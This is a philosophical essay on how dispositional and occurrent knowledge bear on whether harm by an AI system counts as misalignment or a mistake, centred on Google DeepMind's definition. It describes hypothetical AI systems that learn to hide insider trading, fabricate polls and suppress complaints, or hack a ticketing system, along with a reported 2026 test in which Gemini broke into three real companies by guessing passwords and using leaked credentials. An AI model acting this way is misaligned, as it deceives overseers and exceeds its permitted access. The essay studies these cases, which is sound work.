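# Dispositional and occurrent knowledge in judging harm done by AI systems

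## Knowing a fact and having it in mind

Dispositional knowledge is what a mind knows whether or not it is thinking about it. Occurrent knowledge is the knowledge active in a mind at a particular moment. People who are asleep still know their address dispositionally, even though they aren't thinking about it. Philosophers drew the distinction for humans, but it now matters for AI systems too, because people judging harm done by a system soon ask whether it knew the harm would follow, and "knew" can refer to either kind of knowledge.

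Suppose a company tells an AI agent (a language model that can run commands on a computer) to free disk space on a file server. The agent lists the largest folders, picks one that nobody has opened for two years and deletes it. The folder contained old payroll records that the law required the company to keep. Later, someone asks the same model in a new session whether an employer may throw such records away. The model correctly answers that the employer must keep them for years.

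The agent's deletion of the folder and its later answer are compatible with at least three accounts of what it knew about the retention rule when it deleted the folder.

Perhaps nothing in the job activated the rule. The model can state the rule when asked about payroll law, but a list of folder names and sizes is very different from such a question, and the model's internal state contained no trace of the rule while the agent was choosing what to delete. In that case, the rule was only a stored fact. Or perhaps the word "payroll" in the folder's name did activate the rule, and an engineer with the right instruments could have read it off the model's internal state just before the deletion. If the agent still chose by size and age alone, and would have deleted the same folder at the same point without the rule, then the rule was a represented fact. If the rule also helped to produce the decision,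 it was a used fact, even if other considerations outweighed it. For instance, the agent might have left the payroll folder until last because of the rule, and deleted it only when deleting the other folders had not freed enough space.

Some definitions, including Google DeepMind's, separate misalignment from mistakes by what the system knew. The same deleted folder can therefore count as either, depending on which account of the deletion is true and which kind of knowledge the definition requires. The remedy may differ too. A line about record-keeping in the agent's instructions could prevent the deletion if the agent knew the rule but didn't bring it to mind, but it would probably help less if the agent had already considered the rule and deleted the folder anyway.

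### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

Philosophers usually state the distinction for belief rather than knowledge. Applying it to knowledge changes little here, since most of them take knowing something to be a way of believing it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous but seldom has the thought. He holds the belief occurrently when it crosses his mind and dispositionally the rest of the time. The dispositional belief is like the solubility of salt. Salt in a dry cupboard is soluble because it would dissolve if somebody dropped it in water. H. H. Price, in lectures available from the Gifford Archives, gave the example of believing for many years, on his teachers' authority, that Rome dates from 753 BC, though he had plainly not been thinking about it all that time.

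A common picture treats memory as a warehouse. The mind stores a representation of a fact, retrieves it for reasoning or planning, and stops using it when attention moves on. Standing beliefs (another name for dispositional ones) differ in accessibility, or how easily a person can retrieve them, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, and some prompts trigger recall better than others. Accessibility already complicates the payroll case, because a direct question about payroll law is about the best possible prompt for recalling the retention rule, while a disk clean-up is a poor one. The model's correct answer afterwards therefore shows that it had stored the rule, but shows very little about how readily it would have recalled the rule during the clean-up.

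Even a direct question can fail to bring a known fact to mind. In *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, Rose and Schaffer (2012) discuss Kate, who has memorised the year of Queen Elizabeth's death for a history test. When she reaches the last question, the teacher announces that one minute remains, and Kate panics and her mind goes blank. She writes "1603", which is right, but feels that she is guessing. Rose and Schaffer think she does believe that Elizabeth died in 1603, because by dispositional belief they mean information available to mind, and Kate has the date in memory. Her panic masks the disposition without removing it, just as packing can keep a glass from breaking when something strikes it, though the glass is still fragile. A language model that fails to produce a rule under one prompt may likewise have the rule stored.

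In *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994), Robert Audi also distinguished beliefs already stored in memory from dispositions to form beliefs. Given a pencil and a minute, most adults who have never multiplied 43 by 17 would come to believe that the answer is 731. It would be strange to say that they had believed it all along. Before working it out, they had only a disposition to form the belief.

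Nottelmann and Peels give a more dramatic case in *Some Metaphysical Implications of a Credible Ethics of Belief*. The logician Gottlob Frege held as a basic law that every property has a set containing exactly the things with that property. Bertrand Russell refuted the law with the property of not being a member of oneself. Frege was able to understand this counterexample and would have accepted it at once if he had thought of it. But he plainly did not believe it beforehand, or he would have given up the law.

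Philosophers disagree about whether people believe obvious truths they have never considered. Most readers have never considered whether they are less than five hundred feet tall. Nottelmann and Peels say that these readers believed it anyway, and call such beliefs tacit. They report that Audi rejects tacit beliefs and holds that every belief is either occurrent or dormant. They define a dormant belief as one that the person has at some time considered and has held true ever since. Rose and Schaffer disagree with Audi, since they credit ordinary adults with dispositional belief in simple truths of arithmetic that those adults have never considered. A popular compromise is to count whatever a person could quickly derive from beliefs they already store. But quickness comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, so the compromise gives no sharp boundary between what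 someone tacitly believes and what they would merely work out.

This dispute matters in the payroll case. The model could have learned in training that employers must keep payroll records, but not that deleting this folder would destroy records this company must keep, because it had never encountered the folder. To reach that conclusion, the agent had to combine the rule with what the folder contained. Until it did, Audi would presumably say that it had only a disposition to believe the deletion was harmful, not a belief. A defender of tacit belief could reply that the inference is too short to matter. Either way, if a definition depends on whether a system caused harm knowingly, the relevant knowledge is about this particular deletion, and the model's answer to a general question about the law doesn't show whether it had that knowledge.

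### What makes a belief occurrent

Philosophers often use the word "occurrent" but seldom explain it. Gary Bartlett's *Occurrent States* (2018), one of the few papers on what the word means, compares three accounts.

One usage equates occurrent states with conscious states, which suits a literature concerned with whether blame requires awareness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* adopts this usage, describing occurrent beliefs as "consciously thought, considered, or felt". Under it, we can't say whether the payroll agent's states were occurrent until we know whether language models are conscious.

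Bartlett also considers the idea that an occurrent state is the manifestation of a disposition, as actual dissolving manifests solubility. This seems more promising for machines, which have many dispositions, but it is hard to say what the manifestation of a belief would be. The usual answer is a conscious thought. Rose and Schaffer, for example, describe dispositional belief as a disposition to have the felt experience of endorsing a thought, which brings back the question of consciousness. If the manifestation were outward behaviour instead, the retention rule would be occurrent only when it showed in what the agent did. That definition would rule out the history in which the rule was present but idle before anyone had looked inside the model.

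Bartlett finds both accounts inadequate and proposes that occurrent states are active states. Kate's exam helps show the appeal of this proposal. Rose and Schaffer suspect that her memory of the date was still guiding what she wrote, even though she could not consciously recall it. If they are right, the memory was active without her being aware of it. An investigator can study whether a state is active in a brain or a computer without a theory of consciousness. The other two accounts, at least as philosophers normally fill them in, do not allow this, so activity is the sense of "occurrent" that anyone judging the payroll agent can apply.

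"Active" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either that a fact is present in the processing or that the processing uses it. In the warehouse picture these go together, because the mind fetches a fact in order to reason with it. In a language model, a fact may be present without being used.

### How a language model stores and computes

Training sets a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how it responds to any input. The weights stay the same whether the model is writing a poem or clearing a disk. To respond, the model breaks its input into tokens, roughly words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists go through many layers, each of which updates a token's list with information from the tokens before it, so the numbers for "records" can come to reflect that "payroll" precedes it. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token.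 The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations, which, unlike the weights, change with the input.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text becomes part of the input, so a rule the model writes there is available to every later pass. A rule may also be present in the activations without appearing in the chain of thought.

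Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply the philosophers' distinction to language models. They propose that dispositional representations are in the weights and that occurrent ones appear in the activations when the model responds to a prompt. The proposal comes in a footnote responding to a worry from the philosopher Grace Helton, who argues that nothing counts as a belief unless it can change in response to evidence. The weights no longer change after training, so by Helton's standard they seem to contain no beliefs. The activations do change as new evidence enters the prompt, so a model might have occurrent beliefs but no dispositional ones, only fixed representations in its weights. In the payroll case, whether the stored rule counts as a belief matters less than whether it got from the weights into the activations while the agent was working.

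The mapping helps here because it gives "stored" and "active" a physical meaning and replaces a question about the agent's mind with one that an engineer can investigate. It has to refer to a particular time, because the agent's job takes many passes through the model. The rule might be present in the activations when the model reads the folder's name but have faded by the time it writes the command to delete the folder.

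The mapping doesn't account for whether the system used what it knew. The retention rule is dispositional if only the weights contain it and occurrent if the activations carry it, whether it has no effect or moves the payroll folder to the end of the queue. So two of the three histories are classified the same way. Goldstein and Levinstein remark that the representations in the weights "could guide action and inference", but that describes what such representations can do, not how to tell whether one of them did so on a given occasion.

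Elsewhere in the paper, they treat use as a separate condition on representation, and their main example shows why it has to be separate. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read specific information from a model's activations, to classify each of the sixty-four squares as black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. This result does not prove that the probes had found a representation of the board that the model used. The activations might contain just the list of moves, and a powerful enough probe could have learned the rules of Othello and worked out the board from the moves. Or the model might keep track of the board in some other way and not use the activations that the probe was reading.

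Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations so that the probe decoded a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which showed that the model was using the information.

The same tests would apply to the payroll agent. A probe could indicate whether the agent's activations encoded the retention rule while it chose folders. To find out whether the rule affected that choice, researchers would have to remove it from the activations and run the job again. If the agent then deleted the payroll folder first instead of last, and edits of the same size elsewhere in the activations did not change the order, that would be good evidence that the agent had used the rule.

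## What Google DeepMind means by "knowingly"

In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, defined a system as misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the intent of its developer. Their paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, calls a harmful output a mistake when the system did not know that the output would have harmful consequences that the developer did not intend. According to a footnote, the definition relies on "a very expansive notion of what it means to know something". The paper later gives a more precise definition, which differs from the short one by more than the footnote suggests.

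### Sorting harms by their remedy

Shah and colleagues consider harm on the scale of humanity and group it by the precautions that would prevent it. Preventing misuse, where a user deliberately directs a system to do harm, means keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad actors. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault, and preventing them often requires new norms or institutions. The remaining categories, misalignment and mistakes, cover cases where one system's outputs do the damage and the user didn't ask for it.

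Google DeepMind treats a misaligned system as an adversary. Besides better training, DeepMind proposes methods that computer security uses against an untrusted insider, such as monitoring and limits on access. A mistake involves no adversary, so DeepMind expects ordinary safety engineering to work about as well as it does for human error. Developers can test the system, deploy it in stages, and pass its actions through a separate safety check before they take effect in the physical world. They can also make the system more capable, since DeepMind attributes mistakes to a lack of capability or information. DeepMind thinks mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, and leaves them out of the rest of the paper.

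This purpose explains why Google DeepMind wanted such a broad notion of knowledge. Suppose a bank's model marks down loan applicants from a minority group. The bank has to fix the model or its training, whether or not the model could report its own bias. But if a system did harm only because nobody told it something, the remedy is to tell it. "Knowingly" separates faults in the system from gaps in its information, and has little to do with whether the system deserves blame. Google DeepMind also says that its groups overlap and don't cover everything, so a few borderline cases would not be a serious problem for its account.

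### Reasons inside the system and outside it

In the precise version, behaviour is misaligned if it does harm for what Google DeepMind calls intrinsic reasons, and the system's designers wouldn't endorse those reasons. Google DeepMind counts a reason as intrinsic if the system could in principle predict it, and concludes that any such factor must be present in the system, its training process, or both. A factor counts if researchers could train a probe to predict it from the model's activations, even if the system can't put it into words. In that sense, the system "knows" about the reason for its output.

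Extrinsic reasons lie in the environment. In one of Google DeepMind's examples, a system makes a joke about death to a user who, unknown to the system, is at a funeral. The joke would normally be funny, and it does harm only because of a circumstance that nobody told the system about, so it is a mistake. The same is true in another example, where an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line without knowing that it needs maintenance. The line burns out and the power fails.

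Intrinsic reasons divide roughly into incorrect inputs to training, such as bad data or a badly chosen reward, and flawed cognition, such as an unwanted goal. A hypothetical trading system has both. During training, its developers reward it for making money and penalise it when they catch it trading on inside information. This teaches the system to avoid getting caught, which it can do while still committing fraud. Training might even select for a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraudulent ones. Such a system would sincerely deny having broken the law if asked.

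Shah and colleagues still count this as misalignment, because the training process rewarded undetected fraud and some part of the model may track whether an action will be caught and influence what the system does. Under their definition, a system can be misaligned even if it is sincere. Otherwise, a developer could make misalignment count as a mistake by training systems to forget what they had done.

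Under the precise definition, knowledge can be in the training process without being in the model. Google DeepMind's example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Raters give better marks to answers that match their own views, so the model learns to agree with people. The weights may contain only this habit of agreeing and no information about how the raters behaved. The raters' preference is still an intrinsic reason, even though the model doesn't store, represent or use it as a fact. This goes beyond what philosophers would call dispositional knowledge.

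Under Google DeepMind's precise definition, the thing known is the reason for the output, whereas in ordinary speech causing harm knowingly means being aware that harm will follow. In the biased loan model, one part changes the evaluation according to the applicant's protected status, and a probe might find that part. But the model might contain nothing about what happens to people who can't get a loan. It would be misaligned by the precise definition, but few people would say that it had harmed anyone knowingly.

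### Two readings of the definition

The precise definition alone would make causes decisive. But Google DeepMind describes informed oversight, its general strategy against misalignment, in terms that suggest something broader. If overseers knew everything the system "knew" when it produced an output, and always judged correctly whether to endorse that output, they could rule out misalignment. Google DeepMind includes in what the system knows "all information contained in the system", even heuristics that training has built in and the system can't describe, which it compares to a person's unconscious biases.

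On one reading (the containment reading), a system knows all the information it contains, whether or not that information was active.

The causal reading is narrower and counts only the factors that helped produce the output. It has good support in the text, because the harm has to occur *for* intrinsic reasons and nearly every example of flawed cognition in the paper is something that influences the output. In the sycophancy case, for instance, a part of the model infers the user's opinion, and that inference influences the answer. The paper also explains one of its examples of a mistake by the location of the cause. A system designs a novel compound, which turns out to have destructive properties that the system did not know about. The paper calls this a mistake because "the reason for the harmful output is in the environment".

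The passages can be reconciled. Overseers can't tell in advance which information will affect an output, so they would want access to all of it, even if only the information that had an effect matters for classifying a harm afterwards. This is probably the most charitable interpretation, but it leaves a difficulty with the definition of a mistake, which concerns knowledge of *consequences*. Google DeepMind says it makes "know" precise there too by means of intrinsic reasons. But a consequence comes after the output, so it can't be a reason for it. Only the system's expectation of the consequence can be a reason, and a system may expect a harm without that expectation affecting what it does. Such a system counts as knowing under the containment reading, but its expectation is irrelevant under the causal reading.

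The containment reading also needs a limit. Google DeepMind infers that a factor must be present because the system could in principle predict it, but this doesn't follow. Audi's distinction between stored beliefs and dispositions to form beliefs implies that a system may be able to work out an answer it hasn't stored. For example, a system good enough at chemistry to design the harmful compound might well have predicted its destructive properties if someone had asked. If "contained" includes whatever a system could derive, Google DeepMind's own example of a mistake could become misalignment. If it includes only what the system has already stored or computed, the example remains a mistake, but "could in principle predict" is then too broad a test.

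### Glue on pizza

The best test of the two readings is an example that Shah and colleagues mention only briefly and call a mistake. AI systems sometimes fail to recognise sarcasm and repeat a joke as serious advice, such as adding glue to a pizza to make the cheese stick.

A language model that gives this advice may well store the fact that glue is not food, and would answer correctly if asked whether to eat it. On the containment reading, the system therefore had the information needed to recognize its advice as harmful, so the output should count as misalignment. But Google DeepMind puts it in the other group. Either the company doesn't mean that a system knows everything it contains, or it has misclassified its own example.

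The causal reading does better at first, because the fact that people shouldn't eat glue played no part in producing the advice and would have counted against it if the model had taken it into account. But the model's tendency to treat jokes as sincere did help produce the advice. The system in the funeral case lacked the crucial information, whereas here the sarcastic text was in the model's training data or in what it was reading. The tendency came from training, a probe might detect whether the model was treating the text as sincere, and no designer would endorse serving glue. The tendency therefore looks like an intrinsic reason, which would again make the advice misalignment.

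The paper's verdict could be defended in two ways. Perhaps the cause was a general habit of trusting sources, which the designers do endorse, and the problem arose because this source was unusual. Or perhaps failing to notice sarcasm is the absence of something, and an absence is not a factor present in the system. The first defense is too broad, because it would also excuse the loan model. Its designers presumably endorse learning from past lending decisions in general, and could blame the bias on unusual features of the data. The second has some force, but it makes the verdict depend largely on whether one describes a fault as a bad habit or a missing skill, and many faults can be described either way.

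Google DeepMind probably classified the example by its remedy and not by applying its test for knowledge. A more capable model would recognize the joke, so the example belongs with the harms that more capability would prevent. Classifying by remedy fits Google DeepMind's stated purpose, but it doesn't settle this case, because oversight, its main remedy for misalignment, would also have worked. Any overseer who read the advice would have rejected it.

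### The payroll agent

In all three accounts of the payroll deletion, the weights stored the rule that employers must keep such records. Under the containment reading, all three are therefore misalignment, whether or not the rule ever reached the activations. This assumes either that storing the general rule is enough or that the short step from the rule to this folder counts as something the agent contained.

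The causal reading separates the accounts, though not quite as one would expect. In the account where the agent used the rule, left the payroll folder until last and then deleted it anyway, the rule delayed the deletion. The agent deleted the folder because it gave more weight to disk space than to a legal duty. This weighting is a factor inside the system that its designers would presumably not endorse, so the deletion counts as misalignment.

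In the other two accounts, the agent chose folders by size and age, and the rule was either inactive or active without effect. Whether the deletion was a mistake depends on what the designers think of that method. It was a mistake if they regard the method as sensible and think it happened to go wrong. It was misalignment if they would never have accepted an agent that ignores the word "payroll" in a folder's name, because the method is then an intrinsic reason they disapprove of. The verdict does not depend on what the agent knew about the law. Anyone who wants the agent's information about the *harm* to matter has to add a requirement that Shah and colleagues don't state, such as that this information played a part in the decision.

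### Knowing the harm and knowing the developer's intent

Both short definitions involve knowing that harm will follow and knowing that the developer does not intend it. A system can know either without the other. The payroll agent might realise that it is destroying records the law requires, but take an instruction to clear out everything older than two years as the company's decision to accept that. Or it might know that its instructions put personnel files off limits, but delete the folder because it believes the folder holds only duplicates that nobody would miss.

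The authors don't say whether a system must know both that it is causing harm and that it is acting against its developer's intent, but their examples suggest that the second can be enough. In a footnote, they count a system as misaligned if training has taught it to believe that its developer is wrong and that some harmful action is good. Another of their hypothetical systems plans a city and knows that most people would dislike the plan, but thinks they would agree "if they knew better". It fabricates polls and hides complaints to get the plan adopted. Neither system thinks it is doing harm. In the diagram that introduces the four groups, the authors describe misalignment as the system taking actions "that it knows the developer didn't intend", without mentioning harm.

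Google DeepMind gives no matching example of a system that foresees the harm but sincerely believes that its developer wants it. The harm would be a mistake under the wording of Google DeepMind's definition, because the system did not know that its output would have harmful consequences *that the developer did not intend*. This case is important for AI agents because they often work from incomplete instructions and have to guess what their developers and users would permit.

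### Google's later documents and the Gemini break-ins

Google has used other definitions of misalignment alongside this one from the start. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, a blog post published the same day as the paper, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) wrote that misalignment occurs when a system pursues a goal different from human intentions. They did not mention knowledge, and they called mistakes "accidents". In their example, a system asked to book cinema tickets hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that are already taken.

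The company's Frontier Safety Framework, its published rules for handling severe risks from its most capable models, doesn't use the knowledge test either. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced a new version in September 2025, it wrote about misaligned models that might interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The glossary in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published that April, refers to "misaligned propensities" without defining them by what a model knows. The document still directs readers to the 2025 paper for safeguards and does not revise that paper's definition. The framework may differ from the paper because a company deciding whether to release a model wants to know what the model tends to do, and can't yet ask what it knew when it caused a particular harm.

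That question came up after Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a security test in May 2026. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the exercise required Gemini to retrieve information from software belonging to a fictional company, which happened to share its name with a real one. The model was not supposed to have internet access, but it did. In one case it guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in a public repository. It stopped when it realised the companies were real.

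Google did not consider Gemini's break-ins misalignment and called them "mistaken identity", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays reports by The Verge and the Wall Street Journal. The article does not show that Google was applying the 2025 definition, but the reasoning is similar. Gemini's task was to break into something, and by Google's account it did not know that these targets were outside the exercise, so it did not know that it was acting against its developer's intent.

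The containment reading could give a different answer. If, when Gemini guessed the password, the material it had found online already showed that a company was real, the system contained the information it needed, even if it had not yet drawn the conclusion. The classification also affected disclosure, because Google gave its view that the break-ins were not misalignment as the reason it had not disclosed them before the Wall Street Journal approached it.

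## The view that stored knowledge is enough

On the broadest view of knowledge, the payroll agent deleted the folder knowingly because its weights stored the rule that employers must keep such records. It doesn't matter whether the rule was active during the clean-up. This view is close to the containment reading of Google DeepMind's definition, but its support comes mostly from what people say about each other. This section assumes for now that the step from the general rule to this particular folder is short enough to ignore.

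### Why stored knowledge seems to count

Rose and Schaffer point out that most adults have known since early childhood that 7 + 5 = 12, although they have thought about it only now and then. If people knew only what they were thinking about at the time, they would repeatedly lose and regain this knowledge, and someone in dreamless sleep would know nothing.

Distraction doesn't seem to remove knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ishtiyaque Haji's example of Tara, who drinks a third gin and tonic. She believes that it is wrong to get drunk but doesn't think about this while drinking. Haji holds that she may still be to blame. A friend who reminded her wouldn't be telling her anything new, and "I wasn't thinking about it" would be a poor excuse.

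Experts also rely on knowledge that they never bring to mind. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, give the example of cyclists, who typically begin a right turn by steering left. Competent cyclists use this information whenever they turn, but few can state it, and most would say the opposite if asked. The information is active, because it is guiding the cyclist's hands, even though the cyclist isn't conscious of it. The example therefore counts against a standard that requires conscious thought, but not against one that only requires the information to be active. Tara and the sleeping adult are better evidence that stored knowledge is enough.

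The strongest argument for this view is about incentives, and it doesn't depend on how people use the word "know". Suppose only active facts count as knowledge. Then an agent that checks each deletion against what it has learned about the law, and deletes the payroll folder anyway, has done harm knowingly, while an agent that never checks has made a mistake. A developer who wanted a good safety record could therefore train its agents to work fast and skip any step in which they might recall a reason to stop. The agents would do at least as much harm, but less of it would count as misalignment. If stored facts also count as knowledge, the developer gains nothing by this training.

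### Does Kate believe the answer?

The example of Kate, the panicking examinee, comes from a debate that the philosopher Colin Radford began in 1966, when he used a similar student to argue that people can know things they don't believe. Rose and Schaffer replied that Kate does believe the date, and they tested this reply on ordinary English speakers.

Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel had already used Kate's story in a survey. They asked one group whether Kate knew the date and another whether she believed it. About 87 per cent of the first group said she knew it, but only 37 per cent of the second said she believed it. Rose and Schaffer began by asking each participant both questions and found much the same pattern, with just over half saying that Kate knew the date and did not believe it. They suspected that many participants had taken "believe" to mean feeling confident, so they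 tried three ways of bringing out the dispositional sense of the word.

In one version, Rose and Schaffer explained in brackets that by belief they meant still holding the information in mind, "even if she could not access it". With this explanation, 61 per cent said that Kate both knew and believed the date. Another version kept the plain question about Kate but first asked participants whether her friend Dave, who had studied with her and was asleep in bed during the exam, believed the date. For Dave, 83 per cent said he did. For Kate, 47 per cent said she had both knowledge and belief, the most common answer. Finally, they asked whether Kate was "disposed to believe" the date, and 55 per cent ascribed both to her.

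The version with Dave is the most convincing, because nobody told the participants how to understand "believe". The explanation in brackets nearly supplies the answer, and Rose and Schaffer accept that some readers may see it as a mere stipulation. But the samples were small (the 47 per cent was 25 people), and about a fifth of participants in each revised version still said that Kate knew the date without believing it. Rose and Schaffer suspect that this is mostly noise.

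The studies are decent evidence that people use both words for information that someone has stored but can't recall at that moment, but much weaker evidence about how they use *knowingly*. Most people say Kate knew the date, but it would be odd to say she knowingly gave the right answer, since she thought she was guessing. If that is right, an agent can know a fact that makes its action harmful without doing the harm knowingly.

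### Holding a fact and living by it

"Dispositional" can mean that someone holds a piece of information and is ready to produce it, or that they are disposed to act on it, and the two are easy to confuse. Rose and Schaffer mean the first. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle also required the second. For Ryle, a person who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will say so when asked, but will also skate warily and warn other skaters.

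Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, builds on Ryle's broader meaning. In one of his examples, Juliet is a philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet her black students never look bright to her, an insightful comment from one of them surprises her more than it should, and her bias affects her grading. Schwitzgebel calls her sincere endorsement of equality a judgment, which is a passing event. For him, a belief is a whole pattern of speech, feeling and action, and Juliet has only part of it. He compares her to his computer, which is stable except when it has recently run a print job, and concludes that it is not quite right to say either that she believes in equality or that she doesn't.

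The payroll agent may be in a similar position. It states the law correctly in conversation but, if this deletion is typical, ignores the law when it clears disks. On Schwitzgebel's account, it would only partly believe that employers must keep payroll records. If knowledge requires belief, as Rose and Schaffer hold, it is then doubtful whether the agent fully knew the rule. The deletion would therefore be evidence that the agent lacked the knowledge needed for the deletion to count as misalignment.

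A defender of stored knowledge could avoid this by denying that knowledge requires belief. Schwitzgebel suggests that knowledge may be something like a capacity and belief something like a tendency. In another of his examples, Ben reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work has closed, but the next morning he drives straight towards it. Afterwards Ben could naturally say both "I knew the bridge was closed" and "I forgot the bridge was closed". He was able to respond correctly but didn't tend to. Similarly, the agent could have known the retention rule without fully believing it. But the defender then can't also use Rose and Schaffer's reply about Kate, because that reply defends the claim that knowledge requires belief.

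The agent may also have believed the rule and deleted the folder anyway. Schwitzgebel imagines a skater who thinks the ice is thin but warns nobody, because he would love to watch the others fall through. His silence does not count against his belief. Likewise, an agent that cared nothing for the law would delete the folder even if it firmly believed the rule. One deletion therefore can't show whether the agent only half believed the rule or was indifferent to it.

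Whether an AI system can have beliefs depends on which dispositions count towards belief. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that language agents, which combine a language model with a memory file and a way of making plans, have beliefs according to theories based only on behaviour and reasoning. Schwitzgebel's theory also includes dispositions to conscious experience, so on their reading an agent without consciousness could be at most a borderline believer. Their best candidate for an agent's belief is a sentence in its memory file. If the payroll agent had such a file and the retention rule was only in the weights, the rule would not be among the clearest examples of what the agent believed.

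### Would anything still be a mistake?

The main objection to the view is that it leaves almost no room for mistakes. As an argument, it runs:

1. A system causes harm knowingly if it stores the facts that show its action to be harmful.
2. A model trained on much of the public record stores enough to recognise most of the harms it could cause.
3. So such a model causes most of its harms knowingly.
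4. A definition that separates misalignment from mistakes by what the system knew would therefore count nearly all of them as misalignment.

This would defeat the purpose of the distinction, which was to match harms with remedies, because a system that failed to think of the retention rule would get the same label as one that overrode it.

The view also has the odd consequence that adding legal textbooks to the training data could turn an agent's mistakes into misalignment without changing what the agent does. Two agents might delete the same folder because it is large and old. Only one of them learned about payroll law in training, and that knowledge was not active when it chose. On this view, that agent is misaligned and the other is mistaken, even though they made the same decision in the same way.

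The second premise holds better for general facts than for particular ones. Google DeepMind's joking system could not have learned from public text that its user was at a funeral, so some harms would still be mistakes. But agents learn a lot about particular situations from the files, emails and logs they read as they work. The payroll agent could see the folder's name and had learned the law in training, and it needed little else. The objection is therefore strong for agents that work with a company's documents, but weaker for a chatbot that has seen one sentence from a stranger.

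Someone could coherently accept the conclusion and say that something is wrong with a model that has the facts and does harm anyway. However, the word "knowingly" would then add very little, and it would be clearer to define misalignment as harm that the system had the information to avoid.

### Counting only what is easy to recall

A better reply is to count a stored fact as known only if the system can readily call it up. Neil Levy set a similar limit for people in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014). He argues that people are to blame for a bad action only if they are conscious of at least some of the facts that make it bad, meaning that those facts are "personally available" to them.

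Caruso (2015), in *Précis of Neil Levy’s Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, quotes Levy's definition, on which information is personally available when it is "online" and the agent can retrieve it "effortlessly and easily" for use in reasoning. Retrieval is easy enough if "a large range of ordinary cues" would bring the information to mind without a leading question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* contrast such information with information a person holds only dispositionally, some of which is hard to retrieve. They add that Levy set a stricter requirement in an earlier book. Levy's test does not require any particular feeling, so engineers could try to apply it to a language model.

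Investigators applying this view to the payroll agent would need to know how readily the ordinary features of a clean-up, such as a folder's name or a mention of employees, lead the agent to recall the rule.

One of Levy's cases shows why a limit is needed. In 1987 Kenneth Parks, a Canadian with a history of sleepwalking, got up from his couch, drove 23 kilometres to the home of his parents-in-law, strangled his father-in-law into unconsciousness and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. Parks presumably still knew that killing is wrong, in the way that sleeping people know their address. But the trial court accepted that he had been sleepwalking and acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal. Levy explains that sleepwalkers run through well-practised routines that hardly respond to anything else they know. The example of sleep therefore supports the claim that stored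 knowledge is knowledge, but it also suggests that such knowledge is not enough to make someone responsible.

Levy's test requires information to be easy for the agent to retrieve and, as Caruso reports, to be shaping the agent's thought or behaviour. A defender of stored knowledge can use only the first requirement, because information that is shaping thought or behaviour is already active.

How easily a person can retrieve what they know depends on what they are trying to do. Elga and Rayo ask their readers whether any English word ends in "mt". Many people are stuck for a while, although they know the answer, "dreamt", and could spell it without hesitation. Elga and Rayo say that these people already had the information, and that solving the puzzle makes it available for a new purpose.

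They record such differences in an access table. Each row pairs a situation in which someone has to make a choice or answer a question with the information immediately available to them there. For someone stuck on the puzzle, the fact that "dreamt" ends in "mt" appears in the row for spelling "dreamt" but not in the row for finding a word with that ending. In another of their examples, Jack can say which apartment Beatrice Ogden lives in when he hears her name, but can't name the person in apartment 23-H. If we say simply that Jack believes Ogden lives there, we predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say that he doesn't, we predict that he can answer neither. The table correctly shows that he can answer only the first. The philosopher Schwarz similarly describes overlooking an easy checkmate in chess as a problem of access, not ignorance.

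In a later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo give each choice situation its own set of probabilities, which the agent uses to judge its options. On that model, deleting the payroll folder could be reasonable given what the agent had access to while clearing the disk, even though it would have advised against the deletion in a conversation about payroll law.

An access table describes what the payroll agent could recall and when, but it doesn't settle whether the agent knew the rule. Elga and Rayo consider and reject the suggestion that a person believes something if the information is available in at least one row, which is close to an unrestricted version of the view that stored knowledge is enough. Their rule of thumb is to ascribe a belief when the table predicts "a sufficient portion" of the behaviour that people associate with that belief. They do not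 say how much is sufficient, and they doubt that any simple principle could capture the relationship between access tables and belief.

### Recall rates for the payroll agent

Suppose engineers ran the payroll agent's model a hundred times in each of four situations and counted the runs in which the retention rule appeared, either in the model's text or in a probe's reading of its activations. All the figures here are invented.

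| Situation | Runs in which the rule came up |
|---|---|
| Someone asks whether an employer may throw away old payroll records | 98 |
| Someone asks the model to check a list of planned deletions for problems | 70 |
| The agent is clearing a disk and sees a folder called "payroll" | 30 |
| The agent is clearing a disk and sees the same folder under the name "archive_3" | 4 |

The rule is clearly stored, and the model would nearly always pass a test on payroll law. In the agent's situation, though, it would recall the rule in only three runs out of ten. The agent therefore knew the rule if the cut-off for knowing is 25 per cent, but not if it is 50 per cent. Nothing about ease of recall makes 50 per cent special, though it may seem a natural place to draw the line. It is similarly unclear whether a person knows a neighbour's name if they can remember it on three attempts out of ten.

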